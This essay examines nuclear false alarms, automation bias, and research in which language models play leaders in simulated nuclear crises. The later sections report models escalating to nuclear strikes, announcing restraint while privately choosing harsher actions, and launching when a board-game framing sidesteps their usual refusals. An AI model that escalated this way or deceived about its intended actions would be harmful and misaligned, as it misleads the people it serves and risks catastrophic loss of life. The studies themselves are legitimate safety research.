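Brown told Carter that the incidents had weakened his confidence in the computers. He was also determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first. Both worries concern the "always" half of the dilemma, which people tend to forget when they discuss false alarms.

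The senators denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war, since starting bomber engines falls far short of sending bombers to their targets. But the political scientist Scott Sagan thought officials might have gone further if the alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, according to the National Security Archive's summary of his view.

One story from the period supports Sagan. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with a call at three in the morning. Odom reported some 250 Soviet missiles, then called back and said 2,200. Brzezinski believed the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say the other warning systems had detected nothing.

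The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979 and Kimball to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because the hour fits and 2,200 is the sort of number the faulty chip would produce. If so, duty officers with sensor data did not believe the attack was real, while the president's adviser, who had only a number given over the telephone, was preparing to respond to it.

### September 1983: five missiles

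Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in the bunker near Moscow where Stanislav Petrov was on duty. A panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH", and the computer rated the warning highly reliable. It soon reported five American missiles.

In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think sunlight probably caused the false alarm. The sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana had lined up, and high clouds above the field could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The Soviet Union had added the satellites to its warning system only that year.

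Petrov had no confirmation from radar or from the satellites' telescopes (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). The radars' silence was weak evidence of a false alarm at first, because they would have detected real missiles no earlier than about fifteen minutes into a thirty-minute flight. Petrov relied mainly on his training, which had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles. He decided that nobody would start a war with five, and reported a false alarm.

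He was right, but his reasoning would have failed if the clouds had looked like 500 launches or if Washington had begun a war with a small decapitation attack.

People still disagree about what Petrov prevented. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. Forden and colleagues called the incident "all but disastrous", but one of them, Pavel Podvig, later told Korducki that nobody would have launched anything on that information. Petrov was several levels below the people who could order a launch, and they expected to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before giving the order. A Chatham House study suggests that his report may have prevented a preliminary command, which would have left the forces ready to fire but still waiting.

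The popular story that Petrov saved the world single-handed is probably wrong. Podvig's account is more persuasive because it explains why Soviet leaders had little use for launch on warning. They lacked the forward radars that would have given them time to decide, and they expected enough of their missiles to survive an attack. Podvig admits, though, that documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are almost nonexistent, so his account relies on memoirs and interviews.

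The same alarm might be more dangerous now. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking it, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the procedure probably hasn't changed, and that the wording may be meant to keep attackers uncertain.

A fixed trigger that relied only on the warning screens would have fired in 1979 and 1980, and also in 1983 unless its rules ignored small attacks. If it had required satellites and radars to agree, it would not have fired in any of these incidents. Much of the human judgement was therefore a cross-check that engineers could have automated. It would have been harder to write a rule for everything else the officers noticed in June 1980, such as the screens at two command posts showing different attacks.

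### Illustration 1: is the alarm real?

Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. The warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is only about 9%, although most people would guess that it is probably real.

Over a million days there would be 10 attacks, and the system would detect 9.9 of them on average. It would also raise about 100 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

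9.9 / (9.9 + 100) ≈ 9%.

Real attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber them even when the false alarm rate is very low. The actual rate around 1980 was much higher. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about possible threats to North America in eighteen months. Four of these led to a higher-level conference, and none involved an attack. Those four alone amount to one false alarm about every 137 days. At that rate, and on the same assumptions, about 0.1% of alarms would be real.

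If a second sensor performs as well as the first but fails independently, the system can respond only when both report an attack on the same day. The pair will detect about 98% of attacks, slightly fewer than one sensor alone, but will raise a false alarm only once in 100 million days. About 99.9% of the pair's alarms will then be real. This is why the American warning system relies on both satellites and radars.

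The improvement depends on the sensors failing independently. If one in ten of the original false alarms comes from a fault that affects both, such as a bad chip where their data are combined, the pair will give a false alarm about once in 100,000 days, and only about half of all alarms will be real. If every false alarm comes from a shared fault, only 9% of alarms will be real, the same as with one sensor. RAND researchers make the more general point that requiring satellites and radars to agree does not screen out every false alarm.

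The answer also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If officials in a crisis put the chance at 1 in 100 for that day, an alarm from the original single sensor would make them 99% confident that the attack was real. Their estimate might come only from fear, or from a computer program like the one the Soviet Union used in the 1980s to judge the risk of attack. A machine that started from such an estimate would reach the same mistaken confidence.

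### Illustration 2: how often may the machine misfire?

Suppose a country that relies on human decisions faces a 0.5% chance of nuclear attack each year. An automated launch system would frighten its rivals enough to cut this to 0.1%, but with a chance m of firing by mistake. Counting a mistaken launch as exactly as bad as an attack, the machine is worth having only if

0.1% + m < 0.5%,

so m must be below 0.4% a year, or one mistaken launch in 250 years.

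A system that fired at every alarm in the first illustration would have about a 3.6% chance of a mistaken launch each year, nine times the limit. Two fully independent sensors would make the risk negligible. If they had the shared fault that affected one false alarm in ten, the risk would be about 0.36%, just under the limit.

Engineers would struggle to show that a machine had passed. To be 95% confident from experience alone that m was below 0.4%, they would need about 750 years of operation without a misfire. They could simulate millions of years instead, but the simulations would include only faults that somebody had thought of. In 1979, engineers would probably not have included a faulty chip that produced 2s.

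A comparison fairer to the machine would count the launches people might also make by mistake. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, the limit on m rises to 0.5%. But assuming that automation cuts the risk of attack from 0.5% to 0.1% is generous, since a human threat is often believable enough already. If automation reduced the risk only to 0.45%, the limit on m, ignoring human mistakes, would be 0.05%, or once in 2,000 years. Fear of a misfire would also weaken the rival's assurance, which could push the risk of attack back up.

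### What AI could improve, and what could go wrong

AI might well reduce false alarms. Forden and colleagues note that Russian engineers spent more than fifteen years after Petrov's alarm collecting examples of natural events that can look like missiles. A model trained on those examples could plausibly have recognised the sunlit clouds that the 1983 software misidentified as missiles. Lin suggests that AI could also resolve conflicting signals faster. In June 1980, people took half an hour to stand down an alert that a program comparing NORAD's messages with the sensor data could have ended within seconds.

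Horowitz adds that tired, angry or undertrained people make mistakes too. Faster detection might save a few minutes, which could let leaders think slowly instead of reacting on instinct. He also doubts that armed forces would rush to automate early warning completely, because they want their systems to work. The American military already finds it hard to prove that AI systems are safe, and this is a major obstacle to adopting them.

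A model can learn a great deal about what isn't an attack from decades of recordings of clouds, satellites and missile tests. But its examples of nuclear attacks would be simulated, and a real attacker would try to behave differently from them. AI may therefore help more with avoiding false alarms than with recognising an attack.

Because nobody can read a learned model's rules, people have to judge it by its output. Lin points out that they can recognise a bad output only if they can check it against the truth. Doctors can compare a medical program's diagnosis with a biopsy, but the equivalent test for a nuclear warning is to wait and see whether the missiles land.

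An enemy can also attack the warning system. Spoofing means feeding a sensor or program false signals, for example with decoys that give off the right kind of heat. Hacking means breaking into the computers and changing the data or the software. Either could hide a real attack or fake one.

A rival could fake a series of small attacks until the defenders stopped believing their instruments, and then attack, though each fake would risk real retaliation. A third country or a terrorist group might also fake an attack because it wanted the two sides to fight. Horowitz also worries that a government that trusted its algorithm completely would employ fewer watch officers, or none, leaving nobody to question the algorithm.

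Two automated systems could mislead each other without outside interference. After the June 1980 alarms, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert and start a "chain reaction". According to the National Security Archive, an official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

In one hypothetical case, an American program raises a false alarm at 02.00 and moves bombers towards their runways. At 02.03 a Russian program detects the bombers and disperses its mobile missiles. At 02.05 the American program detects the missiles moving and treats this as independent confirmation of the attack, although its own false alarm caused the movement. This is the same shared fault as in the first illustration, but here it involves both countries. No check inside either country would reveal it, though a telephone call between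 the two capitals might, if the programs left time for one.

### Does a human in the loop supply judgement?

Putting a person between the alarm and the launch helps only if that person can disagree with the machine. Until June 1980, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack, which left him no discretion. Hart and Goldwater report that new instructions then required him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor readings first.

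Lin warns that a president could be equally unable to disagree if software supplied one confident recommendation and no other evidence. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence, makes this worse. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with accurate instruments. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. They caught only about 59% of the problems the aid failed to mention, while students without the aid caught 97%. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

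Professional pilots have made mistakes similar to the students', so carelessness may not be the only explanation. In a simulator study that Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, nearly all the pilots who received a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. An officer with this kind of false memory could sincerely report that a second source had confirmed an attack.

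False alarms in the American Patriot air-defence system led to deaths during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and accepted the classification. A British inquiry found that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms, and that they lacked the communications equipment to check with other units.

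On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre explains that the system had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the crew to bring their launchers to readiness, apparently without meaning them to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired by itself once the launchers were ready.

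The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found that the system had operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties among as many as 60 Patriot batteries. This gave the batteries millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate was likely to result in a death.

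These crews had less time than a president would probably have, and they were protecting themselves from an apparent attack. But they were trained soldiers who could have refused to fire, and in the Tornado's case they did not correct the computer's mistake.

People don't always defer to machines. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They gave their own answer, saw advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how competent the adviser was said to be, and measured what participants knew about AI.

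Participants who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Trust in AI, the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also mattered. A short course on a new warning system could therefore turn officers' healthy suspicion into misplaced confidence. However, the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Launch officers have more training, and might be more careful or more used to doing what their equipment indicates.

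The right kind of training can help. Skitka and colleagues found in a later experiment that people made fewer such errors when they had to answer for their accuracy. Other researchers have reduced complacency by letting trainees see an automated aid fail. A launch officer could train on alarms that are mostly false, with separate sensor data to check and no penalty for refusing to act on a false one. Petrov had no such protection, and he believed the officials who investigated the alarm had tried to make him a scapegoat.

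A veto that people actually use would also prevent some justified launches, but deterrence would usually still hold. Suppose the warning system detects 99% of attacks and officers wrongly dismiss one real alarm in five. An attacker would still face about a 79% chance of immediate retaliation, and any chance above 1% is often enough to deter it. In many of the remaining cases, surviving submarines could retaliate later. If the same officers dismissed nine in ten false alarms, the yearly risk of a mistaken launch would fall from 3.6% to just under 0.4%.

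## How AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Officers can veto a launch only if the decision is left to them. A machine that assessed the situation and decided on its own, as Lowther and McGiffin proposed, would have no such check, so much would depend on its decisions. Researchers can't test this with real missiles, but since 2024 they have had large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play national leaders in simulated crises.

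In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Schneider and four others put five language models in charge of invented nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to start arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the researchers changed the scenario.

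In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play through whole simulated crises against each other. He recorded the models' reasoning at every step.

### The rules of Payne's game

Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One player led State Alpha, which had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads. The other led State Beta, which had 347 warheads but a much bigger army. Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

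On every turn, each player assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both players chose at the same time, and each saw the other's announcement and action only on the following turn, along with a record of how closely the other's earlier actions had matched its announcements.

Players chose their actions from a list of thirty, which Payne adapted from Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder". He gave each action a number but showed the players only the descriptions. The values included −95 for complete surrender, 0 for returning to pre-crisis positions, 100 for all-out conventional war, 125 for announcing that nuclear weapons were being considered, 450 for a tactical nuclear strike on a military target, 850 for a threat to destroy cities, and 1,000 for full-scale nuclear war. The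 player who chose the higher-numbered action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap. A lead of 5 points won the game outright. Otherwise, the win went to whoever was ahead when time ran out.

Any action at 125 or above also had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, in which the computer replaced it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the player who had the accident knew about it. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the players to consider announcing that an escalation was unintended, but none ever did, and their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Two automated systems reacting to each other's false alarms might need to send such messages.

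### Threats that seldom worked

Each model played 14 games, counting its game against itself twice. The table shows the share of those games in which the model reached each level at least once.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 or above (nuclear signalling) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 450 or above (tactical threshold) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or above (threats against cities) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
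| 1,000 (full-scale nuclear war) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, from announcements upwards, that were followed by another turn. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of them, and after 18% of those at the tactical threshold or above. His appendix gives the second figure as 14%, or 4 of 28 cases. The difference may be a single case, since 5 of 28 is 18%. Opponents de-escalated at a similar overall rate after explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", in 77 of 285 cases (27%).

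These figures are weaker evidence against deterrence than they seem, because in most of these cases the opponent was already fighting. Stopping an attack is harder than preventing one, since the opponent has to give up something it has begun to win. The 25% also needs comparing with how often opponents de-escalated after non-nuclear actions. If that rate was also 25%, the nuclear actions made no difference, but if it was 10%, they helped quite a lot.

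No model chose any of the eight options below zero, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest action any model took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which models chose 45 times, or 6.9% of the time. Models that de-escalated fought less hard but made no concessions. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

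A simpler explanation is that the rules discouraged concessions. If the opponent chose 80, a player who chose 0 faced a gap of 80, while one who conceded by choosing −15 faced a gap of 95 and lost more territory. A concession could help only if it persuaded the opponent to fight less hard later, but the opponent gained territory by fighting harder. The briefings also discouraged concessions. According to one, looking weak would set off "a cascade of defections" among a player's allies.

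### Credible for what?

Payne's most surprising claim is that credibility can speed up a war. Theory suggests that two sides should hold back if they believe each other's threats. Claude's opponents mostly rated it as highly credible, yet Payne reports that when two copies of Claude played each other, they reached nuclear use by turn 4 and one had won by turn 7. Nuclear use probably began on turn 5 instead, because one player said on that turn that both sides had reached only nuclear signalling, and then chose a campaign of several tactical strikes.

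The other two games between copies of the same model don't support a general rule linking credibility to escalation. Two copies of GPT-5.2, which Payne also classes as a high-credibility pair, hardly escalated, playing for 40 turns without going above 125. Two copies of Gemini, the low-credibility pair, escalated fastest, taking nuclear-level action on turn 1 and finishing in nine turns.

It seems to matter more what opponents could trust each model to do. GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, so in games without a deadline its opponents learned that they could attack it safely. Claude did what it announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but when it chose actions between 200 and 500, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. An opponent could be fairly sure that Claude would hit back, but not that its own restraint would keep it safe. In the game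 between two copies of Claude, both sides faced this problem. This fits Myerson's argument that a threat deters only if good behaviour reduces the danger, though one game is very thin evidence.

### GPT-5.2 against the clock

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns that the players knew about, although half of these games ended in an outright win well before it. Excluding its game against itself, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. With a deadline, the median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900.

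In one game, the players competed for rare minerals, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get all of them. On turn 15, GPT-5.2 was behind. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then made a limited nuclear strike and won.

The change makes sense inside the game. A player who fires a nuclear weapon earlier faces retaliation, but on the last turn the game ends before anyone can reply. In the threshold (G + C)/(G + L), a deadline brings L, the loss from punishment, close to zero. For a losing player, it also raises C, what that player loses by doing nothing. Both changes make deterrence harder. A real war would not stop at turn 15, so L would stay large, but a leader who expects to lose the missile silos in ten minutes faces something like the rise in C.

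Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them. The scenarios with deadlines included an enemy planning to overthrow the player's government and an enemy about to launch a nuclear attack, while those without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers. GPT-5.2 may have been responding partly to the stories.

GPT-5.2 also kept some restraint under pressure. Only Gemini chose full-scale nuclear war outright. Two games ended in full-scale war after GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, 950 in one and 725 in the other, and an accident raised it to 1,000, the top of the scale. GPT-5.2 had described the strikes at 725 as "strictly limited to military targets". But stopping one to three steps below the top offers little protection if accidents can cause the remaining escalation.

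### What the 95% counts

The study is best known for its 95% figure, but accounts differ on what that figure measures. King's College London's press release is headlined *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), but it also quotes Payne as saying that there was tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. A commentary from AI Frontiers, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), says the models reached for "the nuclear trigger 95% of the time".

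Payne uses the 95% figure for two things. In 20 of the 21 games, both sides took at least the mildest nuclear step. He also gives 95% as the share of games with tactical nuclear use, which he defines as any action numbered 450 or above. Both can be true, but the actions at 850 and 950 are threats, so a game could count as nuclear use even if nobody used a nuclear weapon. Payne seems to have found three occasions on which a player made such a threat before anyone had used one. If nobody used one later in those games either, the share of games in which a nuclear weapon was used would be 17 out of 21, or 81%.

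The 95% is also a share of games, not decisions. Of the players' roughly 650 choices, only 28 were at 450 or above and came before a game's last turn. Even if both players had also chosen 450 or above on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 choices, or about 11%.

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time when an enemy used nuclear weapons, but that percentage includes cases where the enemy had only talked about using them.

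Corrected, the result is still alarming, because at least four games in five probably included a nuclear strike.

### From the game to a launch decision

Payne says that 21 games are enough to identify major patterns but not to be statistically confident about all of them. A larger tournament would fix that but not the scoring, which is a more serious obstacle to applying the results to a real launch. The contest resembled the imaginary war-planning program that scored only territory. Nuclear exchanges reduced a player's forces, but players lost no points for destroyed cities. Models that played to win may therefore have been responding correctly to the rules they were given.

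Payne's instructions also gave the players personalities. They described Beta's leader as "unpredictable, cunning, dramatic", with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". Payne calls Gemini "the Madman", partly because it wrote about using its "intuitive with bravado" style on purpose, but that phrase came from its instructions. Claude wrote similar lines when it played Beta. Payne answers that all three models played both leaders and still behaved very differently from one another, and that GPT-5.2 never described unpredictability as a strategy. This is good support for the differences between the models, but it doesn't show how much of their shared aggression came from the instructions.

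Some briefings came close to recommending nuclear weapons. The one about a threatened government said that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason but that "all options must be considered". The one about an imminent attack said that success required "decisive nuclear action" and that whoever struck first would probably survive. This was the scenario in which Gemini chose full-scale war. Under these conditions, Ellsberg's critical risk is low and even a peaceful government might fire.

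Accidents in the game could only make an action more severe. In reality a missile can fail to launch or an order can get lost, so a fairer simulation would sometimes have replaced an action with a milder one. The accident rate was also very high. A player who took ten nuclear-level actions, each with a 10% risk of an accident, had about a 65% chance of at least one.

The lack of real stakes is a weaker objection than it seems, because the officials in Pauly's Cold War games weren't in any danger either and were still reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But they weren't playing under Payne's rules, and Payne had no human players for comparison. People told that only territory counted might have used nuclear weapons too.

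### Newer models, different answers

Other researchers have since changed the task and got very different results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in March 2026, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini. Each model advised Alpha, a country with nuclear weapons, against Beta, which had none and couldn't retaliate. Touchent scripted the first nine rounds and asked the models for a decision only in the tenth and last. Alpha was losing badly in one version, level with Beta in another, and winning by 55% to 10% in a third, where it had no need to fire.

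GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every version. Claude Opus 4.6, answering in English, launched in 90% of runs when it was losing and never when it was level or ahead. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none when Touchent gave it the same prompt in Japanese. In the same strategic situation, adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37%.

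Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch. The game format therefore removes a safeguard that a real user might encounter. A launch rate of 93% also describes how a model plays a game in which its leaders have told it to win.

In the largest test of this kind, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), eight models advised real countries on policy, without playing against an opponent. Of the scenarios, 76 were about crises or conflicts. The models chose from five options, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. In those 76 scenarios, they chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of their answers but threatened it in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

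That seems to contradict Payne, but repetition explains part of the difference. His average game gave the two players about 31 choices between them. If each choice carried a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found for any model, about 45% of games would include nuclear use at least once. The remaining gap probably comes from the rules and from each side's escalation provoking the other's.

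Jensen and colleagues asked the models every benchmark question five times, with the options in random order, and the five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the escalation questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and not in others. A government that gave launch authority to such a model would not know what would trigger a launch, so it could not tell its rival. The models also chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may reflect real differences in policy.

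Claude Sonnet's behavior in simulated nuclear crises depends heavily on the task. Version 4 reached the tactical nuclear threshold in 86% of its games in Payne's study. Version 4.6 launched in 97% of Touchent's English runs when it was losing. Version 4.5 never chose to use nuclear weapons in the study by Jensen and colleagues. Updates between versions might explain some of this variation, but the three tasks differ far more than the models do.

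All the models Payne tested are now out of date. Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, before his study came out, and by December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released newer generations. The benchmark that Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) announced on 3 December also used older models, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5. These results don't show whether newer models are more or less careful.

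A more realistic scenario may also produce calmer play. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay thinks Payne's abstract crises offer limited insight into how real ones escalate. He ran hundreds of simulations of specific wars, including one over Taiwan in 2030. Sides usually used nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the regional war, and that use tended to stay limited. Most wars ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Keay found the same threshold for nuclear use in exercises with human players. But he had given the model military doctrine and lessons from war games, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint, so some of that agreement may come from these inputs.

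In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two AI-led nuclear states with a border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows whether escalation comes from the model, the instructions or the scoring. An experiment could separate these by changing one at a time, for example by replaying Payne's games with a heavy penalty for lost cities. If the models then made concessions, the scoring would have been the main cause.

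So far, the games are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that they are useful as stress tests for AI systems that influence decisions, but can't show that a system is safe to use. For example, GPT-5.2 would have looked more restrained if it had been tested only without a deadline. It stayed below the tactical threshold in five of its six games without one, but crossed it in all eight games with one.

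## Conventional weapons that may fire without asking

Governments are wary of letting a machine order a nuclear launch, but some conventional weapons already fire without human approval. Warships' missile defences have an automatic mode because the crew may have only seconds to react, and some armoured vehicles shoot down anti-tank rockets automatically. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, notes that such a system could misidentify a civilian airliner and destroy it. A country can survive a disaster of that kind, so armed forces accept risks with these weapons that they would not accept with nuclear ones.

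### American rules and recent wars

The Pentagon's rules are in Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves once someone has switched them on. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't specify which levels are appropriate. Senior officials have to review a new autonomous weapon before development and again before the armed forces use it. Defences that protect a crewed ship or base from sudden attacks don't need this review if a person supervises them. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

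AI has sped up the choice of targets in recent wars. AI Frontiers reports that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every four minutes. Both sides used AI to track and select targets. In this account, AI helped people find targets but did not attack them on its own. Many officers working at once could have checked every target, though automation bias makes it uncertain how often they would have disagreed with the software.

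In Ukraine, a person usually still chooses what a drone attacks, but some drones can then finish the attack alone, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the target. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the political scientist Lonergan (2025) writes that by the end of 2025 drones had shown they could manoeuvre, evade countermeasures and close in on targets autonomously.

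### Soldiers as a tripwire

A tripwire force is a small group of soldiers stationed with an ally. It is too weak to stop an invasion, but an invader would have to kill some of the soldiers, and their deaths are supposed to compel their government to respond. The Allied garrison in West Berlin was one. If armies replace these soldiers with machines, an invader may no longer have to kill anyone.

This matters because conventional threats must be more credible than nuclear ones to deter an attack. In the earlier nuclear example, a 1% chance of retaliation deterred an attacker who stood to gain 10. If the response would be a conventional war in which the attacker would lose only 40, the threshold rises to 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. Suppose the attacker sees a 60% chance that the protector will fight if its soldiers have died, and a 15% chance if it has lost only drones. Replacing the soldiers with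 drones would then lower the chance below the threshold and make the attack worthwhile.

Tripwires may not work well even when they consist of soldiers. Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that an attacker may seize what it wants before help can arrive, and that the deaths of a few soldiers don't force their government to go to war.

### A drone and a crew of four

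In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, tested how much a crew's presence affects the response to a shootdown. He ran seven games with 28 American players who had military experience. Each team had thirty minutes to plan a response for a senior commander after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. Four teams had lost an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three had lost a similar aircraft whose crew of four had died.

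None of the drone teams recommended a military strike, but all three teams that had lost a crew did. The drone teams proposed responses such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. One drone team agreed that it was "not going to war over a Predator". On one of the teams that had lost a crew, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Two of those three teams also planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

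The split is unlikely to be luck, even with only seven games. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes anyway, the chance that these would be exactly the three teams with a dead crew is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers about a similar incident. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed, even if the pilot had been rescued. They seem to have treated an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious whether or not anybody died.

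Real governments have behaved similarly. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board.

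These results suggest that using drones can help keep a crisis small, but that uncrewed forces make poor tripwires. An attack on a tripwire is supposed to provoke a strong response, and the loss of a drone tends to provoke a weak one. Rivals may take advantage of this. In another war game, Lin-Greenberg found that players could be more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it was a drone.

Uncrewed forces could still deter by denial. The Atlantic Council reports that the US defence strategy of January 2026 calls for a "strong denial defense" along the chain of islands that includes Japan and Taiwan, and that American planners are increasingly interested in cheap uncrewed weapons. A Chinese admiral who expects drones to sink his landing ships doesn't have to wonder whether Americans would go to war over a broken drone, but he might still wonder whether Washington would let the drones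 fire. Letting them fire without approval would remove that doubt, much as a driver in a game of Chicken removes doubt by throwing out the steering wheel. How well this works in practice is uncertain. Edmonston found in *The Impact of RPA Technology* that scholars had only speculative ideas about whether remotely piloted aircraft deter North Korea.

### RAND's war game

Players in a war game at RAND did use automatic firing to show that they were serious. Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues described the game in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It took place in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had AI and autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives the sequence of moves:

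1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI system that advised its commanders, but the carrier was too old-fashioned for this to matter much.
2. The United States and Japan held a large naval exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. China watched and did nothing.
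3. On the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan sent out forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. They responded by sinking a Chinese submarine with its crew on board. These were the first deaths.
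6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, killing people and damaging ships. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

The Americans said that if the game had continued, they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers. Wong recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring, but that "it was a different game" after the first deaths.

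According to RAND's official summary, players put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment. But China visibly reacted to the exercise only by watching, and it tried a blockade soon afterwards. The signal may have made China more careful about attacking the ships directly, or it may have achieved nothing.

RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing one with the other may not look like a weaker commitment. These conclusions are hard to reconcile. Perhaps allies judge a commitment by how much equipment stays in place, while an enemy considers how many people it would have to kill, but a single game can't settle that.

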